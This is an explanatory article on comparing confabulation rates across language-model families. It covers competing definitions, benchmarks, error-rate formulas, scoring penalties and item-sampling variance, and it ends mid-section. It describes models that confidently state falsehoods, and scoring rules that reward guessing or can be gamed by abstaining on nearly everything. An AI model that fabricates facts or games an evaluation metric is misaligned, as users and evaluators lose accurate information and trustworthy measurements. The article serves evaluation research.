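# Comparing confabulation rates across model families: prompt sampling, balanced and crossover designs, and the limits of single-turn tests

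## What is being measured when model families are compared for confabulation?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model will sometimes describe a court case, a medicine or a book that does not exist in the same fluent tone it uses for real ones. Most researchers call this hallucination, though some call it confabulation. Several companies make competing models, and people want to know whose models do it least. The obvious way to find out is to ask each model the same questions and count the false answers. What that count means depends on which errors the researcher includes, what sort of questions the models receive, and how far anyone can generalise from the replies.

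### Where the term comes from

Psychiatry used the word "confabulation", from the Latin *fabula* (story), long before computer science did. The review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces it to Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients. By 1901 Bonhoeffer had identified a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which an invented memory fills a gap in a real one. The clinical trial *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines confabulation as "the generation of false memories without intention to deceive", and adds that patients feel sure they are right and resist correction.

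Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who had been married for thirty years. When someone asked him how long he had been married, he said four months. When the questioner asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also false. The first answer is a primary confabulation, and the second, which defends it, is a secondary one. Henry lacked the memory and, without lying, gave an answer where "I don't know" would have been accurate.

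Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, report that some writers now prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because it does not suggest that a model perceives anything, is more considerate of people with mental illness, and signals a lack of malicious intent. They also concede that both words are analogies from psychiatry and that many papers use them interchangeably.

Bortolotti prefers to define human confabulation by lack of grounds rather than falsehood, since a person without the relevant evidence may still reach the truth by accident. A test that checks answers against a key cannot detect such cases, because it scores a lucky guess as correct. Counts of confabulation in language models therefore include false statements but leave out true ones made without grounds.

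### Confabulation and semantic illusion

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues proposed a narrower meaning of confabulation, based on whether the model can produce the right answer at all. They take a question that a model has failed and ask it again with different wording, instructions and settings for how the model picks its words, without adding any hints. If the correct answer appears under any of these conditions, the error is a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a psychology puzzle in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If every condition yields a confident wrong answer, the error is a *confabulation*. If no condition yields the right answer but at least one draws an admission of uncertainty, Kim and colleagues label the question "expressed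 uncertainty" and do not count it as a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues tested this on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Of the questions the models failed in the original wording, 62% were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When the prompt also invited the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4%, expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, and semantic illusions hardly changed. Part of the fall in confabulations follows from the labelling rule, under which a question no longer counts as a confabulation if the model admits uncertainty even once in any condition. Even so, a confabulation rate in this narrow sense depends on which prompts the researcher tried. Kim and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on how often the model cannot reach the right answer, because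 one more paraphrase may always bring it out. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from thirty.

The two kinds of error need different tests because they have different remedies. A better prompt may be enough to fix a semantic illusion, so the useful measure is how often the answer is correct as the wording changes. For a confabulation, rewording only rules out that fix, and the researcher then has to supply the missing information and see whether it helps. Correction methods that rely on signs of uncertainty fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and about 4% of the confabulations, while methods that brought in outside knowledge fixed roughly 20% of confabulations. Two models that make the same number of errors on one wording could have quite different mixtures of the two kinds, and testing that wording alone would not reveal the difference.

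An earlier narrow definition conflicts with that of Kim and colleagues. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't, under identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception. When a model answers a question correctly on only some runs, its wrong answers are therefore confabulations for Farquhar and colleagues but semantic illusions for Kim and colleagues, while a stable misconception is a confabulation only for the latter. Both would apply the word to a model that gives a different wrong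 answer every time. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The 2024 sense remains in use, as in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

Here, confabulation has its broad meaning of any false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, even if the statement does not recur or a different wording of the prompt would have prevented it. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) uses the word about as broadly, for fluent and plausible scientific text that is false, but it tests whether models can spot such text, not whether they produce it. Most published data can support only this broad meaning. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on hallucination from 2021 to 2025 and found that few checked whether an error persisted when the prompt was rephrased.

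### One request, two models

Suppose a researcher makes up a novel title, *The Ferryman's Arithmetic*, finds no trace of it in any catalogue, and asks two models from different makers to summarise the plot. Model A confabulates a plot with a widowed heroine, a river town and a drowned brother. Model B *abstains* by replying that it knows of no such novel. Abstaining covers both declining to answer and admitting ignorance.

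The request for the plot of this novel is an *item*. "Summarise *The Ferryman's Arithmetic*" and "How does *The Ferryman's Arithmetic* end?" are two *wordings* of that item if the researcher treats both as ways of asking about the same nonexistent book. The items and wordings in a comparison make up its *stimulus set*. A good set also contains real but little-known novels, because otherwise a model that denied the existence of every book would get a perfect score.

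This is a *single-turn test*, in which the model receives one message and gives one reply. Each request goes into a *fresh session*, so that no earlier exchange can affect the reply. The same request can still produce different replies, because a model builds its text by drawing each fragment at random from a weighted set of possibilities. At a *sampling temperature* near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely fragment, while higher temperatures give less likely ones more of a chance. A *judge*, which can be a person but is more often another language model, then classifies each reply.

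A and B each belong to a *model family*, the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen or Llama. Models in the same family can differ in version and size, as Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B do. The number before the "B" is how many billions of adjustable values the model has.

### Three test situations

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to provoke a false statement, one of which is to ask about something made up, like the invented novel. The right behaviour is different for each.

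In tests of **recall from memory**, the model answers a question with a known answer, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951, without a source to consult. Bang and colleagues generate 5,000 such questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most modern models have trained on it. A correct answer is best, and an abstention counts as a milder failure than a false answer. If a model whose training ended in 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, they consider the answer out of date but not a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. The answer still meets the broad definition, which covers false statements presented as fact. Researchers can avoid this disagreement by leaving out questions whose answers change.

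**Answering from a supplied document.** In these tests, the model gets a passage and must answer from it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses SQuAD-v2, where half the questions have no answer in the passage, and also uses passages that contradict common knowledge. With the second kind, a model is marked wrong for stating the true fact, because its answer is judged against the passage. Tests also differ in how they expect a model to handle a faulty question. In one example from *RefusalBench* (2025), the question is who wrote the third edition of a novel. The passage names the author but mentions no third edition, and the expected reply is just the author's name. Many papers call errors judged against a supplied document *intrinsic* and the rest *extrinsic*, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses this distinction to sort existing benchmarks.

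Some tests ask about **things that do not exist**. Bang and colleagues, for instance, ask about Storyhouse, an invented bookstore in Hong Kong. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names, including titles of creative works, by recombining parts of real ones and discarding any that appeared in a text collection of over two trillion words and word fragments. Answers to these requests are easier to mark, because any information about a thing that does not exist is false. The weakness is that a supposedly invented thing may be real, and Jung and Gonen accept that some of theirs may exist outside the collection.

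A model can do well in one situation and badly in another. Qwen 2.5 7B described invented things as if they were real in only 9.1% of Jung and Gonen's tests, the second-lowest rate among six models, whose rates ranged from 7.3% to 73.3%. On Bang and colleagues' Wikipedia questions, the same model gave wrong answers to 85% of those it attempted, the worst result of thirteen models. The two percentages have different denominators, so the difference between them isn't meaningful, but the change in rank is hard to dismiss. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) raises the general problem by asking what has gone down when a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", and whether it would also go down elsewhere.

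### From a few replies to a claim about a family

If model A invents a plot and model B does not, a researcher needs several inferences to conclude that A's family confabulates more than B's, and each can be wrong even if the others are right.

| Step | What the researcher has | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A reply | A correct label for it |
| Repeats | One reply to a prompt | What the model usually replies |
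| Wordings | One phrasing of the request | The request as people would phrase it |
| Items | One invented novel | Unfamiliar or invented things in general |
| Model version | The model that took the test | The family |
| Number of turns | A first reply | A conversation |

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general form as *M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that measurements *M* on a set of models *F* yield an inference *I* only together with added assumptions *A*. A claim about a model family requires much more than an inference to further questions of the same kind. Even that inference requires test items that are independent of the models (so not in their training data), drawn independently from one population, and numerous enough.

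The **judge** can miss false claims, as Jung and Gonen's data show. They used a language model to decide only whether each reply abstained, and it agreed well with human annotators. But when Jung and Gonen read 64 of the abstentions themselves, 17% contained some other false claim. For example, Model B might say it doesn't know the novel and then credit the supposed author with another novel that doesn't exist, and the reply would still count as an abstention.

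Repeated runs matter because, in cases like Sotorasib, a single run can produce an unusually good or bad answer by chance. This variation may affect the label less than the text. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Llama produced identical text across conditions only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

**Wordings** can reverse a ranking of models. Across Jung and Gonen's six main models, the fabrication rate was 16.2% when the question was whether an invented thing exists and 33.4% when it was what the thing means, which presupposes that it exists. The size of the effect varied by model. On invented terms, GPT-OSS 20B (an OpenAI model, set to a low level of reasoning) went wrong on 4% of the existence questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 14%, but when asked what the term means, they went wrong on 55% and 26% respectively. A researcher who used only one form would have reported a clear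 winner, and which model won would have depended on the form. Kim and colleagues would not accept these two questions as paraphrases, since they ask for different things, but a person curious about *The Ferryman's Arithmetic* might well type either.

The choice of items has a similar effect within a single family. When asked whether invented technical terms exist, Gemini 2.5 Pro erred 3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 18%. Pro did worse than Flash on invented names of events, works and places, erring 29% of the time compared with 22%.

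Bang and colleagues' results differed by **model version** within the Llama family. Llama 3.1 70B declined to answer 52% of their Wikipedia questions, while Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size, declined 20%. The newer model gave more correct answers overall, but a larger share of the answers it attempted were wrong. These results therefore don't provide a single Llama rate to compare with another family's.

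The **number of turns** also affects what is measured. A single-turn test records the primary confabulation but ends before a follow-up question like the one about Henry's children. It therefore can't show whether model A would withdraw its plot or add a publisher and a publication date.

Even when each step of an inference is supported, the whole may not be. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported inferences form a chain only if the second starts from what the first establishes, in the same system, population and conditions. He cites legal-research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucination because the tools retrieved real documents; a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. In comparisons of model families, the system often changes from one step to the next. Jung and Gonen observe that the consumer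 versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web before answering, which often helps them recognise an invented name. A researcher who tests the bare models through a programming interface and a reader who wants to know which chat assistant to trust about books are therefore dealing with different systems under the same name.

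## Why do published comparisons rank the same models differently?

Two published tests rank Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 in opposite order. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) reports a hallucination rate of 26% for Haiku and 81% for GPT-5, while *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) reports 79.5% for Haiku and 64.8% for GPT-5. Both teams may well be right, because they calculate the rate differently, set different tasks and count different things as errors.

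### Three rates from the same replies

Suppose a judge sorts a model's replies into *C* correct answers, *W* wrong answers and *A* abstentions. Researchers usually report one of the following.

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | *W* / (*C* + *W* + *A*) | How often a question gets a wrong answer |
| Error rate when answering | *W* / (*C* + *W*) | How often an answer, once given, is wrong |
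| Guessing rate | *W* / (*W* + *A*) | How often the model gives a wrong answer to a question it fails to get right, instead of abstaining |

The 85% that Bang and colleagues found for Qwen 2.5 7B is an error rate when answering, while Jackson and colleagues' "hallucination rate" is a guessing rate. When a question is about something invented, such as Jung and Gonen's made-up terms, the only right reply is to abstain. *C* is then zero, so the overall error rate equals the guessing rate, and any model that answers at all has an error rate when answering of 100%.

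Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and publishes leaderboards. They gave 36 models 6,000 short factual questions, on subjects from contract law to Python, without search or documents. They told each model that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The other two rates can be calculated from the accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and the guessing rate. GPT-5, for example, answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or 49% of all questions.

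| | GPT-5 (high reasoning) | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39% | 16% |
| Guessing rate | 81% | 26% |
| Overall error rate | 49% | 22% |
| Error rate when answering | 56% | 58% |

Haiku's guessing rate is a third of the other model's and its overall error rate is less than half, but the two models have about the same error rate when they answer. Haiku is therefore the better choice for someone who wants as few wrong answers as possible from a batch of questions, but there is no more reason to believe a given answer because it came from Haiku.

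The last row leaves out partial answers. If the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8, Jackson and colleagues count 25 as partial and 28.0 as wrong. Their formula for the guessing rate includes partial answers in the denominator but not the numerator, so they lower the rate just as abstentions do. Artificial Analysis uses the same formula on its current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

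The error rate when answering depends on whether partial answers count as attempts. Haiku answered 38% of the questions either correctly or wrongly. The lowest share of questions attempted by any of the 36 models was 42% and the next lowest was 65%, so the 42% is almost certainly Haiku's, with partial answers making up the other 4%. If those count as attempts, its error rate when answering falls from 58% to 52%. GPT-5's rate would fall too, but the size of the drop can't be calculated from the published figures, so it is unclear which of the two models does better on this measure.

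### Why a better model can have a worse guessing rate

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience appeared in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum effort setting, has the highest accuracy on it, 68%, and a *net score* (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and the remaining 10% drew abstentions or partial answers. Its error rate when answering is about 24%. Its guessing rate is about 69%, or between 65% and 73% allowing for rounding in the published figures.

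Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and Artificial Analysis gives its guessing rate as 11%. These figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly, for an error rate when answering of about 7%. All three rates favour Carbon, although Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly.

Fable 5.1 has an overall error rate of 22%, the same as Haiku's from the year before on a different edition of the questions, but their guessing rates were 69% and 26%. The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which were 32% of the set for Fable 5.1 and 84% for Haiku. The two rates therefore cover different questions, and a strong model's rate depends mostly on the hardest ones. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to the tenth of the questions on which it now abstains or answers in part, its guessing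 rate would rise to 100% without any more wrong answers.

The guessing rate is still useful because, of the three measures, it comes closest to showing whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the answer. But it is a poor guide to how many false statements a user will see.

### What could reverse a ranking between two tests

HalluHard consists of short conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, in which the model has to cite sources for its factual claims. Outside coding, Fan and colleagues divide the number of false or unsupported claims by the number of claims their judge could check. Abstentions contain no claims, so they aren't counted. This makes the rate similar to the error rate when answering, on which GPT-5 and Haiku were already about level in AA-Omniscience. The denominator can therefore explain why Haiku's large lead disappears on HalluHard, but not why Haiku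 falls 15 points behind GPT-5 and has a higher rate in all four subjects.

The difference in task probably accounts for part of that gap. AA-Omniscience requires only a name, date or number and invites the model to admit ignorance, while HalluHard requires a detailed answer with citations. Haiku did well on AA-Omniscience because it often abstained, and a long answer offers less opportunity for that. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues saw substantially more abstention than in the long answers. Long answers also need more detail, which should favour the model with more knowledge, and GPT-5's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was more than double Haiku's. This explanation fits the figures, but nobody has tested it by giving both models the same questions in both formats.

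In that experiment, models also tended to abstain when asked about invented artworks and research papers but to guess about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known real work leaves enough traces in the training text to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented one leaves none. A test that uses only invented items may therefore underestimate how often a model confabulates about obscure real ones.

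Published comparisons differ in what they count as an error. AA-Omniscience compares an answer with a reference answer. On HalluHard, a claim fails if the cited source does not exist or does not support what the model attributes to it, so a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. Unsupported content is much more common than faulty references. On research questions without web search, 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference, while 84% had content that the source did not support. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, the figures were 28% and 74%. Checking only whether the sources existed would have produced less than half the error rate for either model.

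Comparisons can rank models differently because they score different units. In HalluHard's coding tasks, Fan and colleagues mark a whole reply as a hallucination if it includes even one invented package, function or argument. Rates per reply run higher than rates per claim. If each of five statements in a reply has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, the rate per claim is 10% but the rate per reply is 41%. HalluHard's headline figure is the plain average of three claim rates and one reply rate, so it can't be read directly as the chance that a given claim or reply is false.

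A model's rank can depend on whether it is allowed to search the web. AA-Omniscience allows no tools. Fan and colleagues tested two of the strongest models in their study with and without web search, and the order of the two reversed in every subject.

| HalluHard rate (%) | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | Opus 4.5, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
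| Legal cases | 33.5 | 44.8 | 35.6 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 84.0 | 52.6 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 85.6 | 48.8 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 25.7 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 60.0 | 38.2 | 30.2 |

The gap in legal cases with search is small enough to be chance, since each figure rests on at most 1,500 claims, but the gaps in research and medicine are too large for that. With search on, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had almost the same rate of faulty references on research questions, about 7%, but differed in how often the cited source failed to support the claim. Fan and colleagues attribute this difference to the kinds of sources the models found. GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedic pages. If they are right, part of Opus 4.5's advantage comes from citing sources that are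 easier to read and check, and a search tool that opened PDFs might remove it.

Search also affects which families appear in the ranking. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned, and open-weight models (those published for others to run) because their APIs had no built-in search. The ranking with search therefore covers only GPT and Claude.

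**Rankings can depend on how much each model reasons before it answers.** Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning first, and the user can often choose how much. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 had a confabulation rate of 46.4% with reasoning off and 25.7% at the highest setting, while Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings that Fan and colleagues tried. A comparison of the two models on these questions could therefore report a tie or a gap of about 20 points, depending on the settings. Reasoning settings do not explain the reversal between Haiku and GPT-5, however, because GPT-5's rate on HalluHard was lower than Haiku's even with reasoning off (71.8% for GPT-5).

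### What the scoring rewards

Published rankings also disagree because most well-known tests give a model no reason to abstain. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. At least one possible answer must be correct, so the answers' chances of being correct sum to at least 1. Some answer must therefore have a chance above zero of earning the point, while an abstention has none. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same case and names eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam).

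A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is more than an abstention earns only if *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. The net score in AA-Omniscience sets *k* at 1, so a model gains by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of 3, it would need to be more than 75% sure.

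A well-calibrated model that knows the penalty for wrong answers could answer nearly everything on one test and abstain on half of another if the penalties differ. Jackson and colleagues tell their models that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model that answers when it is 40% sure follows that instruction about as well as one that waits until it is 80% sure. Some of the difference in guessing rates may therefore come from how models interpret the instruction rather than how well they judge their own knowledge.

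It is harder to say how much this incentive has shaped the models people use. A model normally can't see the marking scheme during a test, so the incentive has to work through training or through developers' choice of which version to release. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes one such route, in which training that rewards confident, wordy answers over accurate ones pushes a model towards detailed fabrications. But Anthropic and OpenAI developed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 when much the same public benchmarks were in use, and Haiku 4.5 guessed on 26% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, while GPT-5 guessed on 81%. Benchmark scoring may have encouraged guessing in general, but it can't by itself explain a difference that large.

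Penalising errors can favour a model that abstains from every question, although such a model is useless. Its overall error rate and guessing rate are both zero, and its error rate when answering is undefined because it never answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this model would have a net score of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. None of those models came close to abstaining on everything; the highest abstention rate was 58%.

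The guessing rate alone is easier to game. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, from autumn 2026, lists MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest guessing rate, 1%. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy tends to rise with size, and this model is very small, so the most likely explanation is that it abstained on nearly every question. The company also combines accuracy and the guessing rate in a general index of model ability. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience can contribute up to 10 points out of 100, and a low guessing rate up to 5. A model that never answered would get the full 5 points for its guessing rate. With its 2025 figures, GPT-5 would get slightly less in total, with 3.9 points for accuracy and just under 1 for its guessing rate.

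Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might halve the penalty, deducting 0.5 points for a wrong answer instead of 1. Models would then gain less by not answering, but the change would also affect the top of the current leaderboard. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. With a penalty of 0.5, Fable 5.1 would score about 57 and Carbon about 56, a gap small enough to be due to rounding in the published figures. No test can settle which penalty is right, because a wrong answer does much more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz.

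### What a report must state

The most useful figures a researcher can publish are the numbers of correct, wrong, partial and abstaining replies for each model. Readers can use these counts to calculate all three rates, treat partial answers either way and apply whatever penalty suits their purpose. They can't do this with a single rate, because a model with a guessing rate of 26% could know almost nothing or almost everything. Two figures are enough if they determine the shares of correct and wrong answers, as accuracy and the guessing rate do together. Researchers who count claims or whole replies instead of questions also have to state this and give the number of units per model. On HalluHard's legal cases, for instance, Opus 4.5 at low effort produced 1,184 claims to check, while GPT-5.2 at high effort produced 1,477.

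Counts are comparable only if the models faced the same test, so any report of them needs to identify the edition of the questions. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published. It also corrected or replaced others, and it warns that scores from the two editions are not directly comparable. Rankings also vary by subject. In the 2025 edition, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so a different mix of subjects could have put a different model first overall.

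The report should also include the wording of the instructions, especially anything about abstaining or citing sources, any tools the model could use, and the judge. The original AA-Omniscience used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge, and version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed judges for its general index in August, most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one gained 2.7 points.

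A model's name does not fully identify the system that was tested. The leaderboard entry for Fable 5.1 reads "Max, Default Fallback", and an earlier entry for Fable 5 listed Opus 4.8 as the fallback, which suggests that a different model may supply some of the answers. The report should therefore give the exact version, the reasoning setting and any fallback. It should also give the test date, because developers can change what runs under a given name.

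Finally, readers need to know how many times each model was tested. Jackson and colleagues ran the full set once per model. They justify this with ten repeat runs on a sample of models, in which the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005. That figure is probably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it less than half a point on the published scale. On the autumn leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 44 to 43, and a second run could plausibly have reversed their order.

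## How far can a result from a few prompts be generalised?

When Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models, the net scores barely changed. Every run used the same questions, so the result shows how much a score depends on chance in the replies, but not how much it depends on the questions. Someone who wants to know which model confabulates less about contract law needs a result that holds beyond the particular questions Artificial Analysis wrote. The models might have ranked differently on other questions, and no number of repeats with the same ones could reveal that. Psychologists who study language met the same problem in the 1960s, with lists of words.

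### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. Suppose people perform some task, such as spelling, equally well on nouns and verbs. An experimenter who believes nouns are easier draws some nouns and some verbs at random, tests participants on them, and finds that they do better on the nouns. The difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance variation among participants would rarely produce one so large. A second experimenter, who believes verbs are easier, draws other nouns and verbs at random and finds a significant difference in favour of the verbs.

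Both experimenters measured correctly. The first one's nouns really were easier than her verbs, and a new group of participants would probably confirm it. Her mistake was to draw a conclusion about all nouns and verbs from the few she used. She treated the words as a *fixed effect*, which would be the same whichever words she had drawn, but they are a *random effect*, which changes with the draw. Clark called this the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Recruiting more participants does not help, because it only narrows the margin of error around the difference between her particular words and so makes an accident of the draw look more certain.

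In a comparison of language models, items take the place of the words, and repeated replies take the place of the participants. The psychologist has to use different words for nouns and verbs, so the result depends on how hard each word is. A researcher comparing two models has the advantage of being able to give both the same items, so an item that is equally hard for both adds equally to both error counts. But items that are hard for only one model can still distort the comparison. Model A might invent a plot for the made-up novel *The Ferryman's Arithmetic* but reply that it has no information about a second made-up novel, while model B does the reverse. A researcher who tested only the first novel would rank B above A, but testing only the second would reverse the ranking.

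Ball and colleagues looked for this kind of sensitivity in GPT-4, then a leading model. They asked it to count how often a word appeared in a list repeating two words, such as "mango" and "peach", and generated 500 new random lists for each condition. These are the results for lists of 20 words.

| Condition | Correct counts |
|---|---|
| Question first, then a list of mangoes and peaches | 48.2% |
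| List first, then the question | 76.2% |
| Question first, "airedale" and "aspidistra" instead of fruit | 29.6% |
| Question first, mangoes make up about 70% of the list | 30.8% |

If the choice of list were the only source of chance, each percentage would have a margin of error of about ±4 points, but moving the question to the end of the prompt raised the success rate by 28 points. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin is only a lower bound, because it assumes that nothing else about the prompt matters. They tested only GPT-4, which is long out of date, and miscounting mangoes isn't quite confabulation. With only one model, their data show that a success rate can depend on the wording, but not that a ranking can. A ranking changes only if the wording affects one model more than another.

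### The variance of a difference between two models

A simple equation separates these possibilities. Let a score be 1 if a reply confabulates and 0 if it does not. Each score is then a sum of parts:

score = mean + model + item + (model × item) + (model × wording) + residual

The *model* part is how far a model's general rate lies above or below the average, which is what the researcher wants to know. The *item* part is how much an item raises the rate for every model. The *model-by-item interaction* covers items that are unusually hard or easy for one model, and the *model-by-wording interaction* does the same for wordings. The *residual* is everything else, mainly chance variation in a single reply.

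Suppose two models receive the same *n* items, each in the same *v* wordings, and reply *r* times to every prompt. The researcher averages each model's scores and subtracts one average from the other. The mean and the item parts are the same for both models, so they cancel. A wording that was harder for every model would also cancel, so the equation has no separate part for it. The result is the true difference between the models plus error from the two interactions and the residual.

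An average of *n* independent values with variance σ² has variance σ²/*n*. Each model's average contains *n* draws of the model-by-item interaction, *v* draws of the model-by-wording interaction and *nvr* residuals. The errors of the two models are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the difference is

2[σ²(model × item)/*n* + σ²(model × wording)/*v* + σ²(residual)/(*nvr*)].

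The number of repeats, *r*, divides only the residual term, so adding repeats shrinks that term toward zero but leaves the two interaction terms unchanged. The example below uses a variance of 0.063 for both the model-by-item interaction and the residual, and leaves out wording. The margins are for 95% confidence, or 1.96 times the square root of the resulting variance.

| Items | Repeats of each | Replies per model | Margin on the difference |
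|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | ±31 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±22 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

A researcher who runs the middle design and calculates the margin from the repeats alone will get about ±2 points instead of ±22. If the two models are equally prone to confabulate, she will report a significant difference about 85% of the time, and two researchers who each draw their own ten items will get significant results in opposite directions more than a third of the time, as in Coleman's thought experiment.

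The general method behind this calculation is *generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out for psychological tests in 1972. A generalizability study estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source, such as items, raters or occasions. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be, which helps a researcher decide whether to spend money on more items, more wordings or more repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts the method to language models. Its formula is longer than the one above because it gives the margin on a single score as well as on a difference, and the item and wording parts do not cancel in a single score.

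### 270 impossible coding requests

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) gives an idea of how large these variances are in practice. Dasu, Kundu and Tan wrote 270 programming requests that no program can satisfy as worded. Some ask for something a theorem rules out, such as an exact count of the distinct values in a data stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name a software package that does not exist. A smaller group includes misspelled package names and familiar problems with a twist that makes the textbook answer wrong. Each request comes with a note explaining what is wrong with it.

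Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 control items by slightly editing impossible requests to make them possible, for instance by naming a real package that does the same job. They sent all 361 prompts once to each of 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, and had Claude Opus 4.6 mark the 6,137 replies.

The models responded to 54% of the 270 requests with ungrounded code, meaning code that relies on something that doesn't exist or claims to do the impossible. They refused 31% and gave a sound answer to the other 15%, for example by correcting a misspelled name. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest rate of ungrounded code, 23%, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 90%. Only one of the 1,547 replies to the controls was a wrongful refusal, so the better models did not achieve their low rates by refusing everything.

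Dasu and colleagues found that differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%. Eleven requests fooled all 17 models, and ten fooled none. Because every model received the same requests, the 34% cancels when a reader subtracts one model's rate from another's. The uncertainty in the comparison comes from the remaining 51%, which neither the request nor the model explains alone.

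The proportions of variance also depend on which models and requests are tested. A set that includes both CodeLlama 7B from 2023 and much larger models from 2026 has more variance between models than a set of current flagships would. More varied requests would increase the share due to items. Models can also account for more of the variance than items do. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a study in which seven chatbots and search assistants answered voters' questions about the US midterm elections, and accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. One possible reason is that questions about a single election are more alike than a mixture of theorems and package names. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic objected that testing Claude through its API may have left out some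 safeguards, though the researchers say a separate check through the website gave similar results.

The gap between models depends on the kind of item. Dasu and colleagues grouped the models by size and found these rates of ungrounded code.

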